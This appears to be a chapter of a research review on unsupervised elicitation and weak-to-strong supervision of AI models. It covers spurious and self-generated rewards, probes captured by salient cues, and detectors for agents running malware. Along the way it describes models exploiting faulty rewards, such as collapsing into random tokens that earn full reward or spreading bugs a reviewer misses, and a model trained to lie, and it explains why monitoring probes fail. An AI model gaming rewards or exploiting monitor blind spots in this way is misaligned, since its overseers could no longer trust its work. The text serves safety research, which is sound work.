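The low starting accuracies are weak evidence against memorisation. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts ended with a stray space, which made Llama tend to predict a number next and lowered its accuracy. More importantly, a model can have memorised an answer and still fail to give it when prompted badly, so we would see a low score followed by a large improvement whether or not it had memorised the answers.

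Changing the form of the task guards against memorisation better on GSM8K, because other models wrote the solutions that Llama judged. Llama could still have memorised the final answers, but if it had memorised most of them, it should have scored well above 77%. The Claude data is the best evidence against memorisation, though it comes from the experiment that measured success least directly.

Memorisation would not undermine the comparison with ground-truth labels, since a model trained on those labels could use its memory too. It would matter more for superhuman models, because a method that only helps a model recall published answers would not work on questions that nobody has answered.

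### Why answers that fit together might be correct

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, a_2, \dots$ as

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}),$$

where the probabilities come from the pretrained model. For an ideal model, this is the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together, and the order of the questions makes no difference.

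In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% choose mustard or something else for burgers, and ketchup or something else for fries, with each of the four combinations equally common at 17.5%. For burgers alone, mustard is a better guess than mayonnaise, by 35% to 30%, and ketchup is a better guess for fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, with a coherence of −1.74 compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Choosing the best answer to each question separately can therefore give a worse set of answers.

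ICM's mutual predictability differs slightly from coherence because the model predicts each answer from all the others, not only the earlier ones. If 1% of people used vinegar on both foods and nobody used it on only one, each vinegar answer would predict the other perfectly, so vinegar on both would get the same mutual predictability as mayonnaise on both. But its coherence would be only −6.6, because coherence also takes into account how unlikely the first answer is.

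Qiu and colleagues approximately maximise coherence by repeatedly picking a question and sampling a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. They show that simple bootstrapping approximates this procedure under some conditions. Debate between two copies of a model is a special case with only two questions.

The link with accuracy comes from compression. A set of answers with a coherence of −100 takes about 100 bits to describe, and simple sets of answers are less likely to fit known cases by luck. Suppose someone knows the correct answers to $N$ randomly chosen questions. With probability $1 - \delta$, the accuracy of any set of answers on all the questions differs from its accuracy on those $N$ by at most

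$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For $\chi = -100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.32 with 1,000 correct answers and 0.10 with 10,000. The guarantee is fairly loose, and it requires correct answers, which are not available in unsupervised elicitation.

Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining has already supplied the missing supervision. They prove that a lower limit on worst-case accuracy is highest when coherence is measured with the model closest to the source of the correct answers, and they assume that a pretrained model is the closest one available. This assumption seems reasonable for school mathematics, but less so for subjects where most of what people have written is wrong. They also note that a method that maximises a lower limit is not necessarily the best in practice. Their explanation of why coherence alone should be enough, without any correct answers,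 is a conjecture.

The experiments are preliminary. In one, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones for groups of about five related mathematics problems. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the wrong solutions when it read them one at a time. But the honest solutions in a group raised one another's probability more than the wrong ones did, so a measure based on coherence favoured the honest solutions. A very weak judge could therefore get some evidence about work it could not follow, at least when the stronger model did not try to make its false solutions consistent with one another.

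In another experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems over 40 rounds. Its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% on those problems, and from roughly 30% to 40% on a separate set. Individual runs peaked at 45.9% on average, typically around round 20, then fell about 10 points by the end. Qiu and colleagues suggest stopping early, but someone without the correct answers would not know which round was best.

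## Does reinforcement learning need correct rewards?

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and the labeller only scores them. The software company's reviewer might not be able to write a correct long program herself, but the model could still learn to write one if she scored its correct attempts higher than its faulty ones.

In most of the experiments below, the model makes a group of attempts at each question. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose the reviewer scores each program 1 or 0, and gives the wrong score 30% of the time whether or not the program works. Correct programs then average 0.7 and faulty ones 0.3, so training still makes correct programs more likely, but more slowly than it would with error-free scores.

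Systematic errors can do more damage in reinforcement learning than in ordinary fine-tuning. If the reviewer always passes a hidden bug that 5% of programs have, a model that predicts her marks will be wrong about those 5%. But a model trained to earn high marks can write more and more programs with that bug, much as the models did in Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiments.

### Random and wrong rewards

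In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the expectation that a reward that ignores correctness teaches a model nothing about it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on mathematics problems for 300 steps with five different rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| Attempts that earned the reward | Change in accuracy, points |
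|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | +29.1 |
| Those with the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Those matching a label known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| A random half | +21.4 |
| Those with any answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

Random rewards recovered nearly three quarters of the gain from correct ones. But Llama and OLMo models mostly improved little or got worse with random or wrong rewards. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

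Shao and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to what they call code reasoning. Before training, the model wrote Python code, which it could not run, in 65% of its solutions. Those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for solutions without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to over 95%.

They then tested whether the habit of reasoning in Python caused the improvement. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points, but the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. When they gave the format reward only to solutions without Python, it no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding wrong answers without Python still raised accuracy on MATH-500, so code reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

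Random rewards can strengthen a habit even though they reward and penalise it equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, the rule stops pushing a token with a probability of 85% down once it reaches 68%, but never stops pushing it up, because the upper limit would be 102%. A token at 2% is limited in both directions, at 1.6% and 2.4%. Clipping therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Without clipping, random rewards no longer improved the model reliably, and separate runs got better or worse by chance.

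*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes two rival explanations for why models can improve when trained on such rewards. One is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other explanation is that strong models improve under almost any training. The evidence for this is that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

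*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) is evidence that the effect is not limited to Qwen. It gave a partly trained OLMo-2 model random tokens in place of questions and rewarded its attempts at random. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, provided that the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem. Neither the random tokens nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability.

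The starting score also matters. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised ones and found discrepancies, so some of the reported improvement may only correct a poor baseline. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not mean the models became more capable. A new reward that adds 20 points on one of these models may therefore be no better than a random one.

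### Rewarding the most common answer

Reinforcement learning can take its reward from a vote among the model's own answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models attempt each test question 64 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded the attempts that agreed with it. They repeated the vote as training went on. The models trained on the test questions but were never given the correct answers.

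| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH-500, before and after | GPQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9%, 40.2% | 46.7%, 83.4% | 29.1%, 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9%, 24.0% | 55.8%, 83.2% | 33.2%, 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9%, 46.7% | 82.3%, 89.3% | 48.1%, 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6%, 10.0% | 48.6%, 63.7% | 30.8%, 34.1% |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost as well with this method as when it trained on the same questions with the correct answers. Zuo and colleagues report smaller gains for Mistral and DeepSeek models. But when Shao and colleagues tried the method on ten models, it often didn't help those outside the Qwen family, so the benefit seems to depend a lot on the model and settings.

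Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15. The model gives 15 in 40% of its attempts, 12 in 30%, and other answers in the rest, so 15 wins the vote. If each update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5, the share of attempts that give 15 rises to 50% after one update and 84% after five.

Now suppose that 40% of the model's attempts give 12 and 30% give 15, the correct answer. 12 wins the vote, and its share rises to 84% after five updates, while the share for 15 falls to about 8%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under idealised training of this kind, the probability of the most common answer goes to 1 whether or not it is right.

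Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong vote often does little harm. At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's votes were right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that, even when the vote chose a wrong answer, most of the other wrong answers differed from it and so correctly received no reward.

That figure can be high even when training favours a wrong answer. Suppose two of ten attempts give 12 and the other eight all give different answers, one of them the correct 15. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, because seven of the wrong answers get 0. But training makes only the two attempts that give 12 more likely, and it makes the correct one less likely.

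The average can still improve if the correct answer wins often enough, or if something learned on one question helps with others. Some of what the models learned was probably not mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got only 25.9% of problems right on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, compared with 36.3% on the middle level. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged about 2,300 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged about 620 tokens and 71.2% were right. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones is presumably failing for a reason other than weak mathematics, such as rambling until it reaches the token limit. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

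The size of the majority is some evidence of whether its answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 question from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but those in between were unreliable. A developer could leave the in-between answers out of training, or check them with a tool such as a program that redoes the calculation, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes.

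### Rewarding confidence

Some methods do without a vote and reward the model for being sure of itself. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, used entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are. For the next token, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. If the model is torn equally between two tokens, $H$ is 1 bit, and if it gives them 90% and 10%, $H$ is 0.47 bits. The reward is higher when entropy is lower. With this as its only reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did as well as or better than models trained by standard reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled examples.

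*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses a closely related reward called self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token the same probability. Neither reward depends on the correct answer, so both work only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

The same doubt about starting scores applies here. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports improvements across several model families, but notes that Qwen's mathematics models improved so much partly because they had started at or near zero, having failed to follow instructions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) finds that lowering entropy alone is not enough to improve a model.

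### When training goes on for longer

Early gains from rewards a model generates for itself tend not to last. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes and tested it on three other sets of competition problems. With training on two easier datasets, it reached the same peak accuracy as it did when trained with correct answers. With training on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what correct rewards eventually achieved, and then collapsed.

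The model's reward rose sharply at the moment of collapse, because the model had begun to answer almost every problem with a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer. This earns the maximum reward, since all the attempts at a problem agree. The vote had been a fair guide to correctness only while the model was still working through the problems.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

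- They stopped training at the peak, which they found with correct answers to 1% of the problems. This is about 174 answers, so the method is no longer quite unsupervised.
- They took all the votes from the original model before training and never updated them. Training was then much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. A model can't make fixed labels agree with it by giving one answer to everything.
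- They trained only on the third of the problems where the model's attempts agreed most. This needs no correct answers. It delayed the collapse considerably, and accuracy reached about the level of training with correct rewards on the full set.

The last remedy resembles easy-to-hard generalization, except that it treats problems as easy when the model's own answers agree with each other. It would fail on problems where the model is consistently wrong.

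Later studies suggest that collapse is the normal outcome. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared rewards based on voting and on confidence, and found that accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. When it fell depended mainly on the starting model, not on engineering choices. They theorize that all such rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps if its confident answers tend to be correct and fails badly otherwise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports failures under long training for every model it tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which remained stable with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty.

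Training on a small set of questions makes collapse less likely. He et al. found that small-set training avoided collapse even when all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong. Shafayat et al. saw no collapse on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, probably because the model soon gave consistent answers to all of them and had nothing further to learn. Self-made rewards are therefore better suited to a short round of elicitation than to the long training that a company might want.

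### Does the training add ability or only draw it out?

If random rewards can raise a score by 20 points, even correct rewards might mostly elicit what a model can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Its measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this is

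$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose an untrained model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt at each, training has raised the average success rate from 11% to 45%. With 200 attempts at each, the untrained model almost always solves both problems at least once, for an average of 99%, while the trained model solves only the first, for an average of 50%.

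The study found this pattern across several model families and training algorithms, in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Trained models did better than their base models when given few attempts, but worse when given many. The base models could already have produced the trained models' solutions. The study concludes that the training did not extend the models' reasoning, but that training on a stronger model's solutions could.

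One objection is that many attempts also give a model many chances to guess correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the correct one 63% of the time. This objection is weaker for code, because a random program is very unlikely to pass a good set of tests.

A second reply is that the result may depend on the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title and credits a curriculum, a planned order of training problems. Shao and colleagues' results also suggest that correct and spurious rewards have different effects. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote more code at first, then less as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something new.

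The negative result is not much of a problem for elicitation. A correct program that appears once in 200 attempts is of little use to the company if nobody can tell which attempt is correct, so training the model to write it nearly every time is a large improvement. But if training only sharpens what the model already does, the model will not produce solutions that it would almost never have found without training.

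### Where an automatic check can replace the labeller

The company can avoid many of these problems if a computer can check the work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that reinforcement learning for reasoning is strongest in such cases, and that the check can be imperfect as long as it is reliable enough that a higher reward means better work. He et al. have preliminary evidence that rewards from outside the model's own confidence can help it keep improving without the usual collapse. Such rewards can come from checking solutions to problems where checking is easier than solving.

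How much a check settles depends on what it covers:

- A proof checker such as Lean gives no reward for a faulty argument, but people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.
- Tests ignore how convincing a program looks, but a model can learn to pass only the tests, as happened with the two-test reward in Wen and colleagues' study.
- Comparing a final answer with a known one says nothing about the reasoning. It can also reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

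On multiple-choice questions, a model can earn rewards for bad reasoning by guessing the right option. If it reasons wrongly in 40% of its attempts and then in effect guesses among four options, 10% of all attempts will earn a reward despite bad reasoning. With ten options, this falls to 4%. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that models may have systematic preferences among the options, so the wrong options also need careful design.

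A check that is adequate for one model may not be for its successor. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model cannot exploit a scorer's mistake if it is too weak to produce the output that triggers it. In one study it reviews, Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting a faulty reward even after researchers primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did not. The company should therefore expect to keep adding tests as its model improves.

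What Cotra calls fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice, have no such check. Voting doesn't work well for them either, because two good pieces of advice rarely match. The reward then has to come from the judgements of people or of a model, as it did for the assistant that Wen and colleagues trained from Claude 4 Sonnet. A long training run on these tasks gives the model being trained many chances to find the judge's errors.

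## When do these methods draw out something other than the truth?

Suppose the software company has its model label 1,000 programs without the reviewer's marks. Half of the programs happen to begin with a comment saying that a senior engineer approved them, and this comment has nothing to do with whether they work. If a set of labels follows correctness, the model might give each label a probability of 0.8 when it sees all the others. If the labels follow the comment, which is easier to recognise, the probability might be 0.99. With natural logarithms, the mutual predictability of the two sets of labels is

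$$1000\ln 0.8 \approx -223 \quad\text{and}\quad 1000\ln 0.99 \approx -10.$$

A method that maximises mutual predictability would choose the labels that follow the comment. The rule against contradictions would help only where two programs for the same task gave different outputs and both had the comment.

Any method that looks for consistent labels can draw out something other than the truth. It finds a distinction that the model represents clearly and applies confidently, and the most salient such distinction may not be the one between correct and incorrect answers.

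Internal coherence maximization (ICM) did no better than chance on the poems about the sun for a different reason. Wen and colleagues had deliberately not told the model what they preferred. The company has told its model to judge correctness, but the labels might follow the comment anyway.

### An opinion that captured the probe

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that the loss in contrast-consistent search does not favour truth over any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Take any such property, for instance whether a question has an even number of words. Let $h$ be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and suppose a probe gives $p_+ = h$ and $p_- = 1 - h$. Its loss on each question is

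$$\bigl(h - (1 - (1 - h))\bigr)^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0,$$

which is the lowest possible, although the probe only counts words.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probes with intermediate probabilities. For any probe and any set of answers, another probe exists that has the same loss and gives those answers. We can see roughly why by swapping $p_+$ and $p_-$ on a single question. Both terms of the loss treat the two probabilities alike, so the loss stays the same while the answer to that question reverses. We can do this for as many questions as we like. (The published proof uses a different transformation and a slightly corrected loss.)

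The theorems do not show that training would find such a probe. A linear probe can express only some of these properties, and truth might be the most salient of them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds in practice, using three models that are now old. The largest, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters.

In one experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the 50 probes trained by contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting values, instead predicted the added word perfectly.

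The researchers then replaced the random word with a character's opinion. Each prompt said that Alice thought the review was positive, or that she thought it was negative, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. The researchers had to state Alice's opinion five times to get a similar result with one of the other models, which had been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

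In a third experiment, the model had to identify the topic of a text. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search reproduced her wrong answers about companies but were accurate on the other topics. Simpler unsupervised methods mostly remained accurate.

Probes trained on ground truth worked well throughout, so the models still represented the right answers. The unsupervised probes found something more salient.

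It isn't certain that any probe found Alice's beliefs as such. The researchers point out that, in the experiment with her stated opinion, a probe could have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" after her name matched the one at the end of the prompt. That would make the result less interesting as evidence about simulated people, but the probe would still have missed the truth.

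According to Farquhar and colleagues, Collin Burns has replied, more hopefully, that few features behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt the list would be short. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs could be about as consistent as the truth. Even if the list were short, someone would need reliable answers to at least a few questions on which the candidates give different answers.

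### Cues that are easier to find than the truth

Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability overcomes this problem because it is a stricter test of a set of labels than logical consistency, but the example of the approving comment suggests it might not. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on data meant to resemble real use more closely. They did not run ICM, but they included bootstrapped prompting, which takes less compute.

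They also tested ordinary prompting, contrast-consistent search, and a probe that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which paired activations vary most. An easy-to-hard probe learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The models were pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and they had to answer without reasoning first.

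The researchers used ground truth to decide which end of a probe's direction meant "true", as in the original work on contrast-consistent search. This makes the unsupervised probes look somewhat better than they would without that help.

Their first set of tests added a distracting cue to pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. The 8-billion-parameter model had to identify the correct one. The cue favoured one of the two solutions at random:

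- For sycophancy, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions. This cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points.
- For punctuation, one solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- For tense, one solution was in the past or future tense. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

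Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it was the most salient cue. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately, so the explanation is a little circular.

The next test used political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. Every method correctly tracked political leaning when the model was asked whether a statement was left-wing. But nearly every method still tracked political leaning more closely than correctness when the model was asked whether the statement was factually correct.

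An 8-billion-parameter model that answers immediately may not know whether many of these statements are true, but if that were the only problem, its guesses would be unrelated to politics. A similar problem appeared when the task was to identify sexually explicit comments from news sites. Every existing method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

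### Data with hardly any faulty cases

Most benchmarks have roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, but a company looking for malicious code might have thousands of harmless programs and very few malicious ones. This imbalance should be a problem for contrast-consistent search because the method subtracts the average "yes" and "no" activations.

Suppose truth contributes +1 to the activation of a true statement and −1 to that of a false one. If 99% of the claims are correct, truth contributes 0.98 to the average "yes" activation and −0.98 to the average "no" activation. Subtracting these averages leaves a difference of only 0.04 along the truth direction between the two statements about a correct claim, instead of 2. The few incorrect claims still stand out, with a difference of −3.96. But the variance along this direction is only about 4% of what it would be in a balanced dataset,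 so other features are more likely to dominate. If every claim is correct, the subtraction removes truth's contribution completely.

The results on mathematics only partly fit this argument. As expected, probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse than those trained on balanced data. Probes trained only on incorrect solutions should have had the same problem, but they did about as well as those trained on balanced data, or better. Perhaps the model represents some solutions as more wrong than others, which would leave some variation for a probe to find.

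The more realistic test used sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had given a computer. Some agents were only doing an assigned task, while others were also trying to download and run dummy malware. The measure was AUROC (called ROC AUC in EleutherAI's replication), which here is the chance that a random safe sequence scores higher than a random malicious one, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

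When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87. The probe had trained only on the statements about numbers, so the balance of the command data could not affect it. On the 8-billion-parameter model it reached 0.67, whereas contrast-consistent search had reached 0.75 on that model with balanced data. A score of 0.75 means that, when a malicious sequence is paired with a safe one, the malicious one looks safer a quarter of the time.

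*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that performance was already low with balanced data because of salient cues such as length. The safe and malicious sequences were of similar length, so a method that sorted them by length would learn nothing about safety. The dataset also had an accidental clue, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. Even a good score might therefore not come entirely from recognising malice.

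### Confidence about questions with no right answer

A company might ask its model whether a program is elegant, or whether its design will suit customers in five years. Some of these questions have no definite answer, and others are beyond what the model can judge. A good method would score both kinds near the middle of its scale.

To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions that nobody could objectively mark right or wrong. They measured relative confidence as the share of the overall variance that came from variation among the mathematics scores:

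$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(\text{mathematics scores})}{\text{Var}(\text{all scores})},$$

with both kinds of question given equal weight. A method that gave every political opinion a score at the mathematics average would get 100%, and one that scored both kinds of question in exactly the same way would get 50%.

Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method was below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the two kinds of question have the same average score, a method at 60% has scores that are spread about 82% as widely for political opinions as for mathematics.

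The methods did badly for different reasons. Contrast-consistent search separated the examples by subject, which was easy because the mixture was artificial. Bootstrapped prompting ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct. The second failure seems more worrying for real use, because the labels would look like a coherent set of judgements.

### Ensembles and easy labels

If the most salient distinction is the wrong one, the right one may be among the next few. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the main directions of variation found by PCA. In one version, they took a vote across the probes and reversed any probe that disagreed with the others on at least half of the examples. This could help if the probes make different mistakes, but if most of them track the professor's opinion, the vote will too.

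Another version weighted each probe by its AUROC on the easy statements about numbers, so that a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counted about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. The researchers also trained single probes using both the contrast-consistent loss and the easy labels. They hoped the unlabelled data would reveal which distinctions were salient in the hard task, and the easy labels would exclude those unrelated to truth.

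These remedies helped in some cases. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that did not favour political leaning when the prompt asked for factual correctness. But they did not solve the corresponding problem with toxic comments, and no method reliably did well on all three kinds of test.

An earlier remedy did not help much either. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, group the activations into clusters and normalise each cluster separately to remove distracting features. This did not appreciably improve accuracy when Canavan and colleagues tried it on the problems with the professor's opinion. Probes with this normalisation also remained sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In Laurito and colleagues' tests with Mistral-7B, two kinds of probe were 65% and 66% accurate with the default prompt, but 74% to 79% with two other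 prompts.

Easy labels can rule out an alternative to the truth only if the two differ on the easy cases. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. When the model is talking to an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be tracking either.

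Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model until it always lied to rivals about a bit stated in the prompt. Probes trained only on cases where the model addressed an ally had an average AUROC of 0.006 on cases where it addressed a rival, so they ranked the bits almost perfectly backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of case had an AUROC of 1, but they had about twice as much training data and may only have been detecting a copy of the bit from the prompt.

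The game also shows that an ordinary test can miss large differences between probes. With a Llama model, two probes were both 100% accurate on new ally cases, but on the same rival cases one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The company would have a similar problem if it tested a probe only on short programs, where the reviewer's opinion and the truth agree.

Training data that separates truth from other properties a probe might detect instead can help a lot. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), some earlier probes seemed to track whether a model was complying with its instructions. A new probe, trained on examples where truth and compliance differed, had an AUROC of at least 0.900 in two conditions on three models. But building such data requires knowing the correct answers and which other properties to separate from truth.

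### Methods that the stress tests left out

Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong generalization method, so their results do not show that Burns and colleagues' confidence loss would fail in the same way. It might fail that way, because it also strengthens the model's own confident answers. But the weak labels could counteract a misleading cue if the weak supervisor did not follow the same cue.

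The models in the study also could not reason before answering. A model that worked through a mathematics problem might be less influenced by the professor. The study did not cover models that deliberately interfere with elicitation either.

### Why the company might not notice, and what it could check

The researchers found all these failures by comparing the methods' answers with the truth. The company would have no correct answers for long programs, which is why it would be using unsupervised elicitation. Labels that followed an approving comment rather than the truth could still be confident and consistent, and the model could still reproduce them accurately after training. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using these methods to catch AIs that break the law in ways people would not notice. People might not discover that a method didn't work until it failed catastrophically.

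They recommend developing new methods on datasets that contain the difficulties of the intended use. The company could also run some checks of its own:

- It could label 500 programs twice, once with the approving comment and once without it. The comment cannot change whether a program works, so if 60 verdicts change, at least 60 of the 1,000 labels must be wrong.
- It could take long programs that have worked reliably for years, insert a known bug into a copy of each, and see whether the verdicts change. Real bugs may be harder to recognise than planted ones, so passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it.
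- It could repeat the method with different prompts and random starting values. If two sets of labels disagree on 30% of programs, at least one set must be wrong on 15% or more. In the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice, this would have exposed the problem. Agreement is less informative, because in the experiment with her stated opinion different methods all followed it.
- It could check whether the labels are closely related to length, layout or the programmer's name, and whether the model is just as confident about questions that have no answer.

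The first of these checks requires someone to think of the cue. People would probably think of an approving comment, but a very capable model may represent features of a program that no reviewer would notice or could name.

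## Would the results carry over to people supervising a superhuman model?

Most of the weak-label experiments used a small model as the labeller, and most of the students performed well below the best human experts. Whether the results would hold for the software company depends on how a small model differs from the company's reviewer and how these students differ from a model that programs better than anyone. Burns and colleagues name two such differences and think both may have made their results look too good.

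### Copying people may be easier than copying a small model

Burns and colleagues call one of these differences imitation saliency. Imitating people may be easier for future models than imitating much smaller models was for GPT-4, so training could easily produce the human simulator. Burns and colleagues conjecture that if two strong models are equally good at a task, the one better at imitating its labels will do worse after plain fine-tuning.

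Their experiment that put the supervisor's verdict in every question is an extreme case of this, and even the confidence loss may not have helped there on average. They also varied the errors less drastically, by flipping some of the correct labels in each dataset to make several sets exactly as accurate as the small model's labels. In one set, they flipped labels at random. In others, they flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest ones, those the strong ceiling model was least sure about, or those it was most confidently right about. The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between these sets. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training instead of getting worse later. A PGR measured with a small model's labels is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with people who are equally accurate but wrong about different things.

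However, a student that could copy its supervisor won't necessarily do so. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) describes a simple mathematical setting in which the strong model can reproduce the weak labels perfectly and the labels are hardly better than random guesses. The strong model still becomes accurate on new examples, because each label contains a little information about the truth and there are very many labels. "Benign overfitting" means that a model fits the mistakes in its training data without making its other predictions much worse.

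*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion in a different framework. It assumes that the weak labels and the strong model's existing knowledge are both biased, and that training mixes the two. Suppose a program deserves a score of 8, but the model would give it 5 and the reviewer gives it 6. Every mixture of 5 and 6 is below 8, and more labels of the same kind would not help. If the model would give it 9 instead, a mixture with twice as much weight on the model as on the reviewer would be exactly right. But the company could not know this, and the same mixture would be wrong for other programs. The paper also proposes a procedure with better theoretical properties, but describes it as impractical.

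These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the supervisor's mistakes. Roughly, the first applies when the mistakes average out over many labels, and the second when they consistently bias the student towards wrong answers.

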